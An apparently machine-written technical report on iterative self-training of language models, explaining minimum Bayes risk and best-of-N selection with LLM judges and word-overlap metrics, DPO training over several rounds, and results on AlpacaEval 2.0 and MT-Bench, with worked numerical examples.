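# Iterative self-training of language models on outputs they generate and a metric selects

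## The training loop and the terms it uses

Iterative self-training is a way to improve a language model using its own answers. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In self-training, the model answers the same prompt several times, a scoring function ranks the answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The updated model then writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats. The main appeal is avoiding the cost of having people write example answers or compare pairs of answers. However, the scoring function determines which answers count as better, and no scoring function measures quality exactly for open-ended questions.

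### One prompt through one round

Suppose a prompt asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the loop in which the model generates twelve answers, called candidates. They differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Most might recommend vinegar or citric acid, while one might discuss the chemistry of hard water without saying how to clean the kettle. A separate model, Prometheus-2-7B, grades each candidate from 1 to 5 against each of the others, and the average of those grades is the candidate's score. The loop uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. Together with the prompt, they form a preference pair, in which the highest scorer is marked as chosen and the lowest as rejected.

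Wu and colleagues built pairs this way from 3,000 prompts and trained the model on all the pairs, which completes one round. For each later round, they drew 3,000 new prompts and had the newly trained model write the candidates, so the pairs always came from the current model. They ran three rounds and kept Prometheus the same throughout.

The loop has to start with a model that can already answer questions, and a model that has only been pre-trained on raw text may continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer by training it on prompts paired with finished answers, raising the probability of each token in the given answer. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations that its makers generated with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models therefore learned from another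 model's answers before self-training began. Wu and colleagues did not use the official chat versions of Llama-2 because those could carry biases from earlier tuning.

### Drawing the answers and training on them

The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and the twelve answers come out nearly identical. At 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and above 1, unlikely tokens turn up more often than those probabilities imply. A useful setting lies in between, because the model learns little of use from rankings of near-copies or gibberish. When Wu and colleagues used Prometheus to pick among answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, without any training, results improved as the temperature rose but dropped quickly above 1.0. More candidates also helped, up to about twenty, but the researchers used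 twelve for training to save computation.

Greedy decoding removes randomness by taking the most probable token at every step. Wu and colleagues tested their trained models this way, with one answer per question and no selection afterwards. Picking the best of many candidates improves answers even without training, but it requires generating a dozen answers to every question and having a judge compare every pair. A gain under greedy decoding is in the model's weights, so using the model takes no extra computation unless its answers have become longer.

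For the training step, Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO takes preference pairs and adjusts the model to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from before the training, and a coefficient sets how strongly the training keeps the new model close to that copy.

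DPO replaced a longer procedure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They then train the language model to earn high rewards. The usual reason for avoiding this, given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that reliable reward models are hard to train and a poor one can badly damage the language model that learns from it. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers that people compared. Self-training brings back the problem of scoring answers reliably, because no human marks one answer as chosen and something else must score the candidates before DPO has any pairs to learn from.

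### Ways to score an answer

The function that does this scoring is the selection metric, also called the utility metric. A reference-based metric compares an answer with another answer, the reference, while a reference-free metric scores the answer on its own.

The oldest reference-based metrics count words. ROUGE, designed for judging summaries and translations, has several variants. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, calculates the fraction of each text they make up, and combines the two fractions into one score between 0 and 1. If the reference is "boil vinegar in the kettle", the candidate "never boil vinegar in the kettle" scores 0.91 because it contains all five reference words and only one other, although it gives the opposite advice. "Citric acid dissolves limescale" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of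 adjacent words instead. BLEU, a standard metric in machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's words and short word sequences appear in the reference, and penalizes candidates that are too short.

Neural metrics can score two texts as similar even when they use different words. BERTScore turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it, then matches the tokens of one text with the most similar tokens of the other, so "remove" and "dissolve" can count as a partial match. Embedding similarity turns each whole passage into one vector, and two passages score highly when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore takes the prompt into account, as Wu and colleagues point out, so two answers that both ignore the question can still match perfectly.

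An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. Prometheus 2, for example, is a version of the open model Mistral-7b fine-tuned for grading. It takes the prompt, a scoring rubric, the candidate and a reference, and returns a short explanation followed by a grade from 1 to 5. Without the reference, it is a reference-free judge, and Wu and colleagues compared both uses of the model. Other judges read two answers side by side and name the better one. Reward models, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score is preferred. Their scores are also continuous, so they can separate two answers that Prometheus would give the same whole-number grade.

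The prompts used in self-training usually come without trusted answers, called references. Best-of-N selection therefore picks the candidate with the highest reference-free score, which is computed without a trusted answer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection, the procedure in the kettle example, uses the model's other candidates as pseudo-references and picks the candidate with the highest average score against them. Both methods rely on a proxy metric, which stands in for the quality people want but can differ from it.

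### The two benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2.0, one of two tests that recur in this literature, consists of 805 instructions chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge model then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A win rate of 50% means the two models are tied.

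Longer answers tend to raise a model's raw win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's answers under different length instructions with its ordinary answers. The win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when the model was told to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and how hard the instruction is for the opponent. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, scores in the same experiment ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Self-training studies need this correction because the models that Wu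 and colleagues trained on MBR-selected pairs wrote longer answers after every round.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up question as a second turn. In its most common form, a judge model writes an explanation and grades each answer from 1 to 10 without a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues introduced the test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) and found that strong judge models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Wu and colleagues graded their self-trained models on the first turn only because they had trained them on single-turn conversations. They used GPT-4o as the judge on both benchmarks, so the model that graded the final results was not the one that had selected the training data.

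Both tests are old. Llama-3-70b, a 2024 model, already scored 8.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench with plain greedy decoding, which leaves little room for improvement, and *BALSAM* (2025), a paper on Arabic benchmarks, lists MT-Bench among the leaderboards that suffer from saturation. Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking of models correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human users' votes, but *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found lower correlations for alignment benchmarks than at their release, with AlpacaEval among the worst affected. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still lists both tests. They are poor guides to which of today's models is best, but they are still adequate for comparing training methods within one study, where the starting model, the prompts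 and the judge stay fixed. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 of Wu and colleagues had ample room to improve on both tests, since it started at a length-controlled win rate of 5.18% and an MT-Bench score of 5.43.

### Where the method came from

Researchers developed the loop in machine translation, where good automatic metrics already existed. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternating steps. In the Grow step, the model translated each source sentence many times. In the Improve step, a reward model scored the translations, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those above a threshold, then raised the threshold and fine-tuned again on the same pool. A second Grow step added 5.3 points of reward on a German–English test. Human raters preferred every version to the ordinary supervised model, but they rated the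 version with a single Grow step highest, even though a second increased the reward.

Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, kept only the best of 256 candidates per sentence and trained on it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. One of their controls showed that training a model on its own output did not help without this selection. When they trained an English–German model on its own most probable translations, with no metric choosing among candidates, its score on the translation metric Comet20 fell from 57.79 to 57.08. Training on the candidates that a reference-free quality metric ranked first, for the same source sentences, raised it to 59.63.

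Later the same year, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also used the rejected answers for training in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They ranked a model's translations by MBR, using the translation metric BLEURT, and trained the model with DPO to prefer high-ranked translations to low-ranked ones. On a Chinese–English test, the BLEURT score of the model BLOOMZ rose from 59.6 to 62.3, close to the 62.5 it reached without DPO training by choosing among 32 candidates for every sentence. Some rise in BLEURT was to be expected because it was also used to pick the training pairs, but the score on COMET, which was not used to pick them, rose too, from 76.5 to 77.9.

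In October 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general instructions, using an LLM judge instead of the translation metric and three rounds instead of one. In *Better Instruction-Following with Minimum Bayes Risk*, their slides for a spotlight presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe the method as training a model on its own best and worst outputs.

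### Who writes the answers and who scores them

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that terms such as "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. They propose asking what a system improves and who validates the improvement. This report uses a narrower test, in which "self" means only that the answers come from the model in training. If they come from a stronger model, the procedure is distillation, which can give quite different results. Finkelstein and colleagues reached 59.94 on Comet20 with MBR-selected translations from the model itself and 63.51 with translations from the larger PaLM-2 Bison.

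The scores can come from several sources. In the main experiments of Wu and colleagues, they come from an outside judge, Prometheus, and can pass on to the model what Prometheus learned in its own training. Finkelstein and colleagues describe a 2015 translation method in which Shen and colleagues scored a model's samples by their BLEU overlap with human translations. The model can also grade its own candidates, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), or a fixed formula such as ROUGE can score the candidates by comparing them with one another.

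The labels researchers give their methods do not always show whether human judgement entered the training. Yang and colleagues call their training unsupervised, and they used no reference translations. But BLEURT, the metric that ranked their candidates, had been trained on human ratings of translations, so human judgement entered through the metric. ROUGE is a word-counting formula that is not trained on human ratings. When it compares outputs with human translations, its scores reflect some of the translators' knowledge, but when it compares a dozen answers from one model, it can only favour the answer that shares the most words with the rest.

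## Scoring a model's candidates against each other

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection, the procedure in the kettle example, comes down to one formula. Write $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the candidates and $u(y_i, y_j)$ for the utility of $y_i$ with $y_j$ as its reference. The score of a candidate is

$$s(y_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j)$$

and MBR selection takes the candidate with the highest $s$. In best-of-N selection the utility has no second argument, and a candidate's score is simply $u(y_i)$. The name "minimum Bayes risk" comes from decision theory, where the risk of a choice is its expected loss, and the choice with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected utility. An exact expectation would run over every text the model could produce, so the average over $N$ samples is only an estimate.

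*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the rule geometrically. If high utility means that two answers lie close together, the rule picks the answer nearest the centre of the samples. This choice relies on the assumption that the model's distribution of answers is a good substitute for the true one, which few researchers have examined, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025). If nine of twelve candidates share a mistake, their agreement raises the scores of the answers that contain it.

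The sum in the formula includes $j = i$, the comparison of a candidate with itself, although Wu and colleagues describe the procedure in words as a comparison with all the other candidates. This doesn't affect the ranking under ROUGE, because every text scores 1 against itself and every total rises by the same amount. A judge, however, may give one candidate a 5 against itself and another a 3, which can change the ranking. If the first candidate collects 44 points from its comparisons with eleven others and the second collects 45, the self-grades bring their totals to 49 and 48, putting the first ahead.

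### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for a packed lunch for a child with a nut allergy. Candidates A, B and C all suggest a peanut butter sandwich in slightly different words, and D suggests a hummus wrap. With invented but plausible ROUGE scores, the comparisons come out like this:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
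| B | 0.8 | – | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | – | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.43 |

MBR selection picks A and ranks D last. In a round of self-training, A would become the chosen answer and D the rejected one, so training would push the model away from the only safe lunch. Including each candidate's comparison with itself would raise the averages to 0.75, 0.73, 0.70 and 0.58 without changing the order.

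A judge that reads the prompt can reverse the result. Suppose it grades from 1 to 5 as follows, with the graded candidate in the row and the reference in the column:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1.33 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | – | 4.33 |

D now ranks first and C last. The grades also depend on which candidate is the reference. D gets a 4 when A is the reference, but A gets a 1 when D is the reference. ROUGE gives that pair 0.5 in either order.

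D wins only because this judge scores answers against the prompt even when the references ignore it. If it instead scored them by agreement with the peanut butter answers and gave D a 1 each time, A would win again. Judge prompts can encourage this. When Wu and colleagues used Llama-3 models as judges, their prompt described the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert and said a good answer should share its content and style. Under MBR, however, the references came from the same model as the answers being graded.

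Judges do not always follow such instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers in question-answering tests and found that even strong judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The paper treats this as a fault, which it is when the reference is a trusted answer. With pseudo-references it can be an advantage, because a judge that overrules a bad reference saves D.

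### Compromise answers

Consensus can also go wrong even when no candidate contains a mistake. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service prompt about a faulty router that asks for either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR with the translation metric BLEURT picks a reply that mixes both, because the mixture partly resembles each group of candidates.

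To see how often this happens, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 pools of candidates that mixed types of answer. In one set of pools, each instruction had 25 one-sentence replies, 25 paragraphs, 25 lists and 25 tables. The MBR choice from the whole pool was also the MBR choice among answers of its own type in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT. Real models probably mix their answers less evenly, and an answer that isn't the MBR choice for its type may still be good, so these figures are evidence of a weakness in the metrics more than a measure of how often MBR chooses badly.

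The researchers tried several fixes, including ignoring any comparison whose utility falls below a threshold and grouping the candidates, then applying MBR only within the largest group. With 30 candidates per question from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the threshold raised the win rate against GPT-4o on single-turn MT-Bench from 76.3% to 90.0%. It is hard to believe that a model of that size really gives better answers than GPT-4o on nine questions in ten. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus, and the improvement amounts to eleven questions out of 80. On two-turn conversations, the same threshold lowered the win rate from 71.3% to 70.0%.

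Neither repair would help in the nut allergy example. A threshold of 0.6 on the ROUGE scores would leave D with no support, and the largest group of answers recommends peanut butter. Both methods stop MBR from choosing an answer that falls between groups, but they still favor the majority answer.

### What selection adds without training

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of selection alone before they trained anything on its results. They used Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama-3 chat models with 8 and 70 billion. Each model wrote 30 candidates per question at temperature 0.3, and a selection rule picked one as the final answer. The table gives the average change from greedy decoding across the five models, in percentage points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and in points out of 10 on MT-Bench. Beam search, included as a baseline, searches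 for the most probable answer by tracking ten partial answers at a time, rather than choosing among random samples.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, MBR | +3.62 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus, best-of-N | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| BERTScore, MBR | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, MBR | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| Beam search | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| SFR embedder, MBR | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| Longest candidate | −3.51 | −0.04 |

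With Prometheus MBR, Llama-2-13B scored 23.4% on AlpacaEval, slightly above the 22.8% that Llama-2-70B scored with greedy decoding. The judge has only 7 billion parameters, yet using it improved both 70-billion-parameter models by more than three points. Scores improved most on writing tasks and less on mathematics and code. Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning questions have fewer good candidates to find, and that current metrics are poor at identifying them.

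Length explains little of this improvement. Prometheus MBR picked somewhat longer answers than greedy decoding produced, but taking the longest candidate made results worse on both tests. Volunteers also compared answers from Llama-2-70B on 60 prompts, preferring the MBR answer 18 times and the greedy answer 10 times, with 32 ties. For best-of-N the count was 13 to 11. The direction agrees with the automatic scores, but a margin of 18 to 10 could easily arise by chance.

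Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, which is another reason to discount the gains from ROUGE and BERTScore. Wu and colleagues also had Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B sample a single answer, with no selection, from a restricted set of likely tokens at each step. All eight sampling settings beat greedy decoding on AlpacaEval, by 0.40 to 1.50 points. MBR with ROUGE-1 beat it by 1.85 points on the same two models, so much of its advantage may have little to do with comparing candidates. Prometheus MBR beat greedy decoding by 3.35 points, well above the gain from any sampling setting.

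The choice of variant mattered little for ROUGE but a great deal for embedding similarity. On those two models, selecting with ROUGE-2 raised scores by 2.00 points, and selecting with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, raised them by 1.50. Among embedding models, Nomic raised scores by 1.60 points, while NVEmbed lowered them by 0.50 and SFR by 1.45, although all three rank highly on the usual leaderboard for embeddings. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedding models miss fine differences between answers with the same meaning because they are trained to distinguish passages at a high level. SFR also tended to select long answers, which the length correction in AlpacaEval penalises.

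Another baseline, Universal Self-Consistency, selects by agreement alone. A model reads all 30 candidates in one prompt and picks the most consistent one. Wu and colleagues instructed the model to disregard quality and correctness. On two Llama-3.1 models, this method gained 2.35 points over greedy decoding, about half the 4.85 points gained by Prometheus MBR. Agreement among candidates therefore carries information about quality, and a judge that grades quality adds to it.

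### The same judge with and without references

Prometheus is one of six judges that Wu and colleagues tried both ways on MT-Bench. JudgeLM is another family of models fine-tuned for grading, while the Llama-3 models are general chat models given a grading prompt. The first two columns give the average gain over greedy decoding. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's MBR scores and GPT-4o's grades for 30 answers per question, generated by Llama-3-8B at temperature 0.7. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

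| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR | Correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 | 0.119 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 | 0.136 |
| JudgeLM-7b | −0.01 | +0.22 | 0.053 |
| JudgeLM-33b | +0.01 | +0.31 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70b-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 | 0.144 |

MBR beat best-of-N in all 30 pairings of a judge with a model. Within each family the larger judge also gave larger MBR gains.

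The correlations are low. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges do not merely copy the preferences of GPT-4o, which graded the benchmarks. It also means that, by GPT-4o's standard, a judge's ranking of the answers to any one question is mostly noise. A weak signal can still help when there are many candidates. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, picking the top answer of 30 with a correlation of 0.12 would gain about a quarter of a standard deviation. On the same assumption, GPT-4o would score the judge's lowest-rated of twelve candidates above its highest-rated one in nearly four cases out of ten. Preference pairs from such a judge are right more often than not, but they guide the model reliably only when averaged over many prompts.

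### Why MBR beats best-of-N

Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may grade more accurately when they have a reference, or that the averaging may dilute individual grading errors. They leave it to later work to distinguish between these explanations.

Good references help judges. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how often eleven open-weight judges agreed with human annotators about which of two answers was better. Agreement was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% when the judges had an answer from GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. When the judges instead graded single answers from 1 to 5, as Prometheus does, a reference raised agreement from 67.8% to 73.6%.

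But GPT-4o was stronger than any of those judges, while MBR's references are no better than the candidates. With weaker references, Shi and colleagues found much smaller gains. Judges that first wrote their own answer and used it as the reference reached 73.3%, compared with 72.3% for the same style of prompt without a reference, a difference within the margin of error. References from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu-2 raised a small Qwen judge from 71.0% to 73.1%, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge only from 83.2% to 83.4%. Consistent with this, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that when a judge uses its own answer as the reference, its accuracy as a judge comes to depend on how well it answers questions.

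References alone therefore don't easily explain one of Wu and colleagues' results. Llama-3-70B, the strongest judge they tried, gained as much as any other from switching to MBR. When Llama-2-7B wrote both the candidates and the references, Llama-3-70B's selections scored 6.22 under MBR and 5.77 under best-of-N. If references from a much weaker model barely improve a strong judge's accuracy, most of that gap should come from something other than the references.

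Averaging is the obvious explanation, partly because it breaks ties. A judge that grades 30 answers from 1 to 5 must give at least six of them the same grade, and if several share the top grade, best-of-N has no basis for choosing among them. The average of 30 such grades can take 121 different values. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, MBR approaches the best possible choice at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ references, so halving the error takes four times as many references. Averaging only removes errors that vary from one comparison to the next, so it doesn't correct a judge that always favours long answers.

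Shi and colleagues found little benefit from combining references. Judges that voted over references from several frontier models agreed with people 78.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for judges using a single reference. This is only weak evidence against the averaging explanation, because these judges had to choose between two answers and so had no tied grades to break.

Best-of-N selection with a reward model called Starling gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, against 0.28 for Prometheus MBR, and was ahead on three of the five models. Starling returns a continuous score, so ties are rare, which fits the idea that MBR mainly makes up for coarse grades. But Starling also does much better than Prometheus on the chat questions of RewardBench, a test for reward models, so it may be a better judge of this kind of answer. To settle which explanation is right, someone would need to have one judge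 grade each candidate 30 times without a reference, with some randomness in its output, and average the grades. Until then, the safest reading is that MBR gets more out of an imperfect judge, but a good enough reference-free scorer can match it with a fraction of the computation.

### Number of candidates and temperature

Wu and colleagues saw results flatten at around 20 candidates with both best-of-N and MBR. Some of this flattening is inevitable, because the best of a larger sample is only slightly better. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 candidates is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.9 above and the best of 30 is 2.0 above.

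Answers from one model also resemble each other, which reduces what each new one adds. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, work out the effect for errors that samples share. If $M$ answers come from one model and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. At a correlation of 0.5, twelve answers count as 1.8 and thirty as 1.9, and no number of further answers can bring the total above 2. Fang and colleagues, who work at Meta, respond by using four different models and drawing one answer from each at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In self-training only one model writes the candidates, which leaves temperature as the main way to make them differ.

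Wu and colleagues ran their main comparison at a temperature of 0.3, but their results dropped only above 1.0, so the comparison may understate how much selection can help.

### The cost of comparing every pair

A judge has to grade each ordered pair separately, because swapping the candidate and the reference can change the grade. Twelve candidates make $12 \times 11 = 132$ pairs, so 3,000 prompts need 396,000 judge calls, or 432,000 with self-comparisons. Best-of-N needs 36,000, one per candidate. With 20 candidates, MBR would need 1.14 million calls for a modest gain. Each call also takes time because Prometheus writes an explanation before every grade. ROUGE needs only 66 comparisons per prompt, since it gives the same score in both directions, and each comparison is a quick count of shared words.

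Faster text generation saves only a little time. Wu and colleagues tried speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. With Llama-3-70B as both writer and judge, the average time per answer fell from 59.3 to 52.9 seconds, while the number of comparisons stayed the same.

Making fewer comparisons reduces compute more, and the rule doesn't require as many references as candidates. Grading each of twelve candidates against four others would take 144,000 calls for 3,000 prompts. The error would grow by roughly two-thirds if it follows the square-root rate. Another way is to discard weak candidates first, using a reference-free score that takes little compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) mentions this approach in its account of earlier work. Keeping the best four of twelve would take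 12 calls to filter and 12 to compare, or 24 per prompt instead of 132, though a poor filter could discard the best answer.

For some tasks, candidates can be scored without references. Daheim and Gurevych score each candidate against a short list of possibilities, weighted by probability. When a model writes a tutor's reply to a student, for example, the list contains teaching strategies, and a good reply is sound in itself and fits the likely strategies. The computation needed then grows in proportion to the number of candidates. They also tried a cautious version that maximises utility in the worst case, and found that it could lower quality by favouring generic replies.

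*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) achieves a similar saving when answers have a mathematical structure. If the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean of the samples. Computing it takes one pass through the samples, and the result need not equal any of them. Answers to open-ended prompts, such as suggestions for a packed lunch, have no such formula for an average, so they still need comparisons of some kind.

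### Combining metrics

Fang and colleagues combine two metrics that take little compute, typically weighting embedding similarity at 0.6 and ROUGE-L at 0.4, so two answers need both similar meaning and similar wording to score highly. They report that this utility beat Universal Self-Consistency on public tests of truthfulness and legal reasoning and on Meta's own data. The method relies on true answers being more similar to each other than fabricated ones are. That is plausible for invented details such as a false citation, but less so for a popular misconception or an instruction that most candidates overlook.

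The system declines to answer when even the best candidate's average falls below a threshold, such as 0.75. In self-training, the same test could drop a prompt from the training set. For the packed lunch, it would correctly reject A, the peanut butter sandwich, whose ROUGE scores average 0.67. But the formula Fang and colleagues use, like Wu and colleagues' formula, includes each candidate's comparison with itself. This raises A's average to 0.75, which is high enough to pass.

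## Building preference pairs and training over several rounds

A metric's scores change the model only through training, and DPO uses very little of the information in them. Wu and colleagues run the loop as follows:

1. Sample twelve candidates for each prompt from the current model.
2. Score every candidate with the selection metric.
3. Pair the highest-scoring candidate (chosen) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected), and discard the other ten.
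4. Train the current model on the pairs with DPO.
5. Replace the current model with the trained one.
6. Draw a fresh set of prompts and go back to step 1.

Generating each round's candidates with the latest model keeps the preference pairs relevant to the faults it still has. Suppose the starting model often restates the question before answering, and the judge gives those answers lower scores. The first round's pairs train the model to stop doing this. By the third round it may have stopped, and further training on the first model's answers would go towards correcting a fault the model no longer has.

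### The DPO loss

For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Each log-ratio inside the brackets is positive if the answer is more likely under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and negative if it is less likely.

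Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the older reward-based objective, which maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the model's distance from the reference. The best model for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, gives the probability that one answer beats another as $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, leaving the expression in the loss. DPO therefore treats the log-ratios as rewards and adjusts the model until they agree with the pairs.

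Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that, with $\beta = 0.1$ (the value Wu and colleagues used), training brings the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3. The gap of 5 multiplied by $\beta$ is 0.5, so the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = -\log 0.622 = 0.474$. The chosen answer as a whole is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. For a 200-token answer, a log-ratio of +2 means that each token's probability rose by only about 1% on average.

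Log-ratios of −2 and −7 also differ by 5, so they give the same loss of 0.474. Here the chosen answer has fallen to about a seventh of its original probability, and the rejected answer to less than a thousandth. A falling loss therefore does not show that the chosen answer became more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss reaches its lowest values when the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, regardless of what happens to the chosen answer's probability.

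In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely during the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. The model's summaries also got worse, with GPT-4 preferring them to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

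That result may not apply to Wu and colleagues, who made five passes in each round, because Pipano and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01, which ties the model to the reference ten times more weakly, and trained on summaries that the model had not written itself. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, saw no substantial fall when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on its own, regularly renewed solutions to maths problems. Adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability did not help in that setting.

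A fall in the chosen answer's probability is not always harmful. When the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers become more likely, and these may be better or worse. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites earlier work by Razin and colleagues, who found the shift catastrophic only when probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning. In self-training, the chosen answer is only the best of a dozen, so a shift towards a better one would be welcome. Plotting the two log-ratios separately shows whether the chosen answers are losing probability, but finding out which answers are gaining it requires reading new samples from the model.

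### The reference model between rounds

The reference model stays frozen within a round, but the developer can keep or replace it between rounds. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), iterative DPO typically uses the previous round's model as the new reference. Wu and colleagues do not say which model they used as the reference after the first round. They probably replaced the reference each round, because their algorithm starts each round's training from the previous round's model, and DPO conventionally uses its starting model as the reference.

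If the reference model is renewed each round, the loss starts every round at 0.693, and $\beta$ restrains only the movement within that round. If each of three rounds raises an answer's log-ratio by 2, each round makes the answer about 7.4 times as likely, and together they make it about 400 times as likely. With a fixed reference, later rounds start with a gap already present between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{gap})$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.5 for a gap of 0 but only 0.18 for a gap of 15. Pairs the model has already learned to separate therefore have less effect on training, and the whole run stays tied to the original model.

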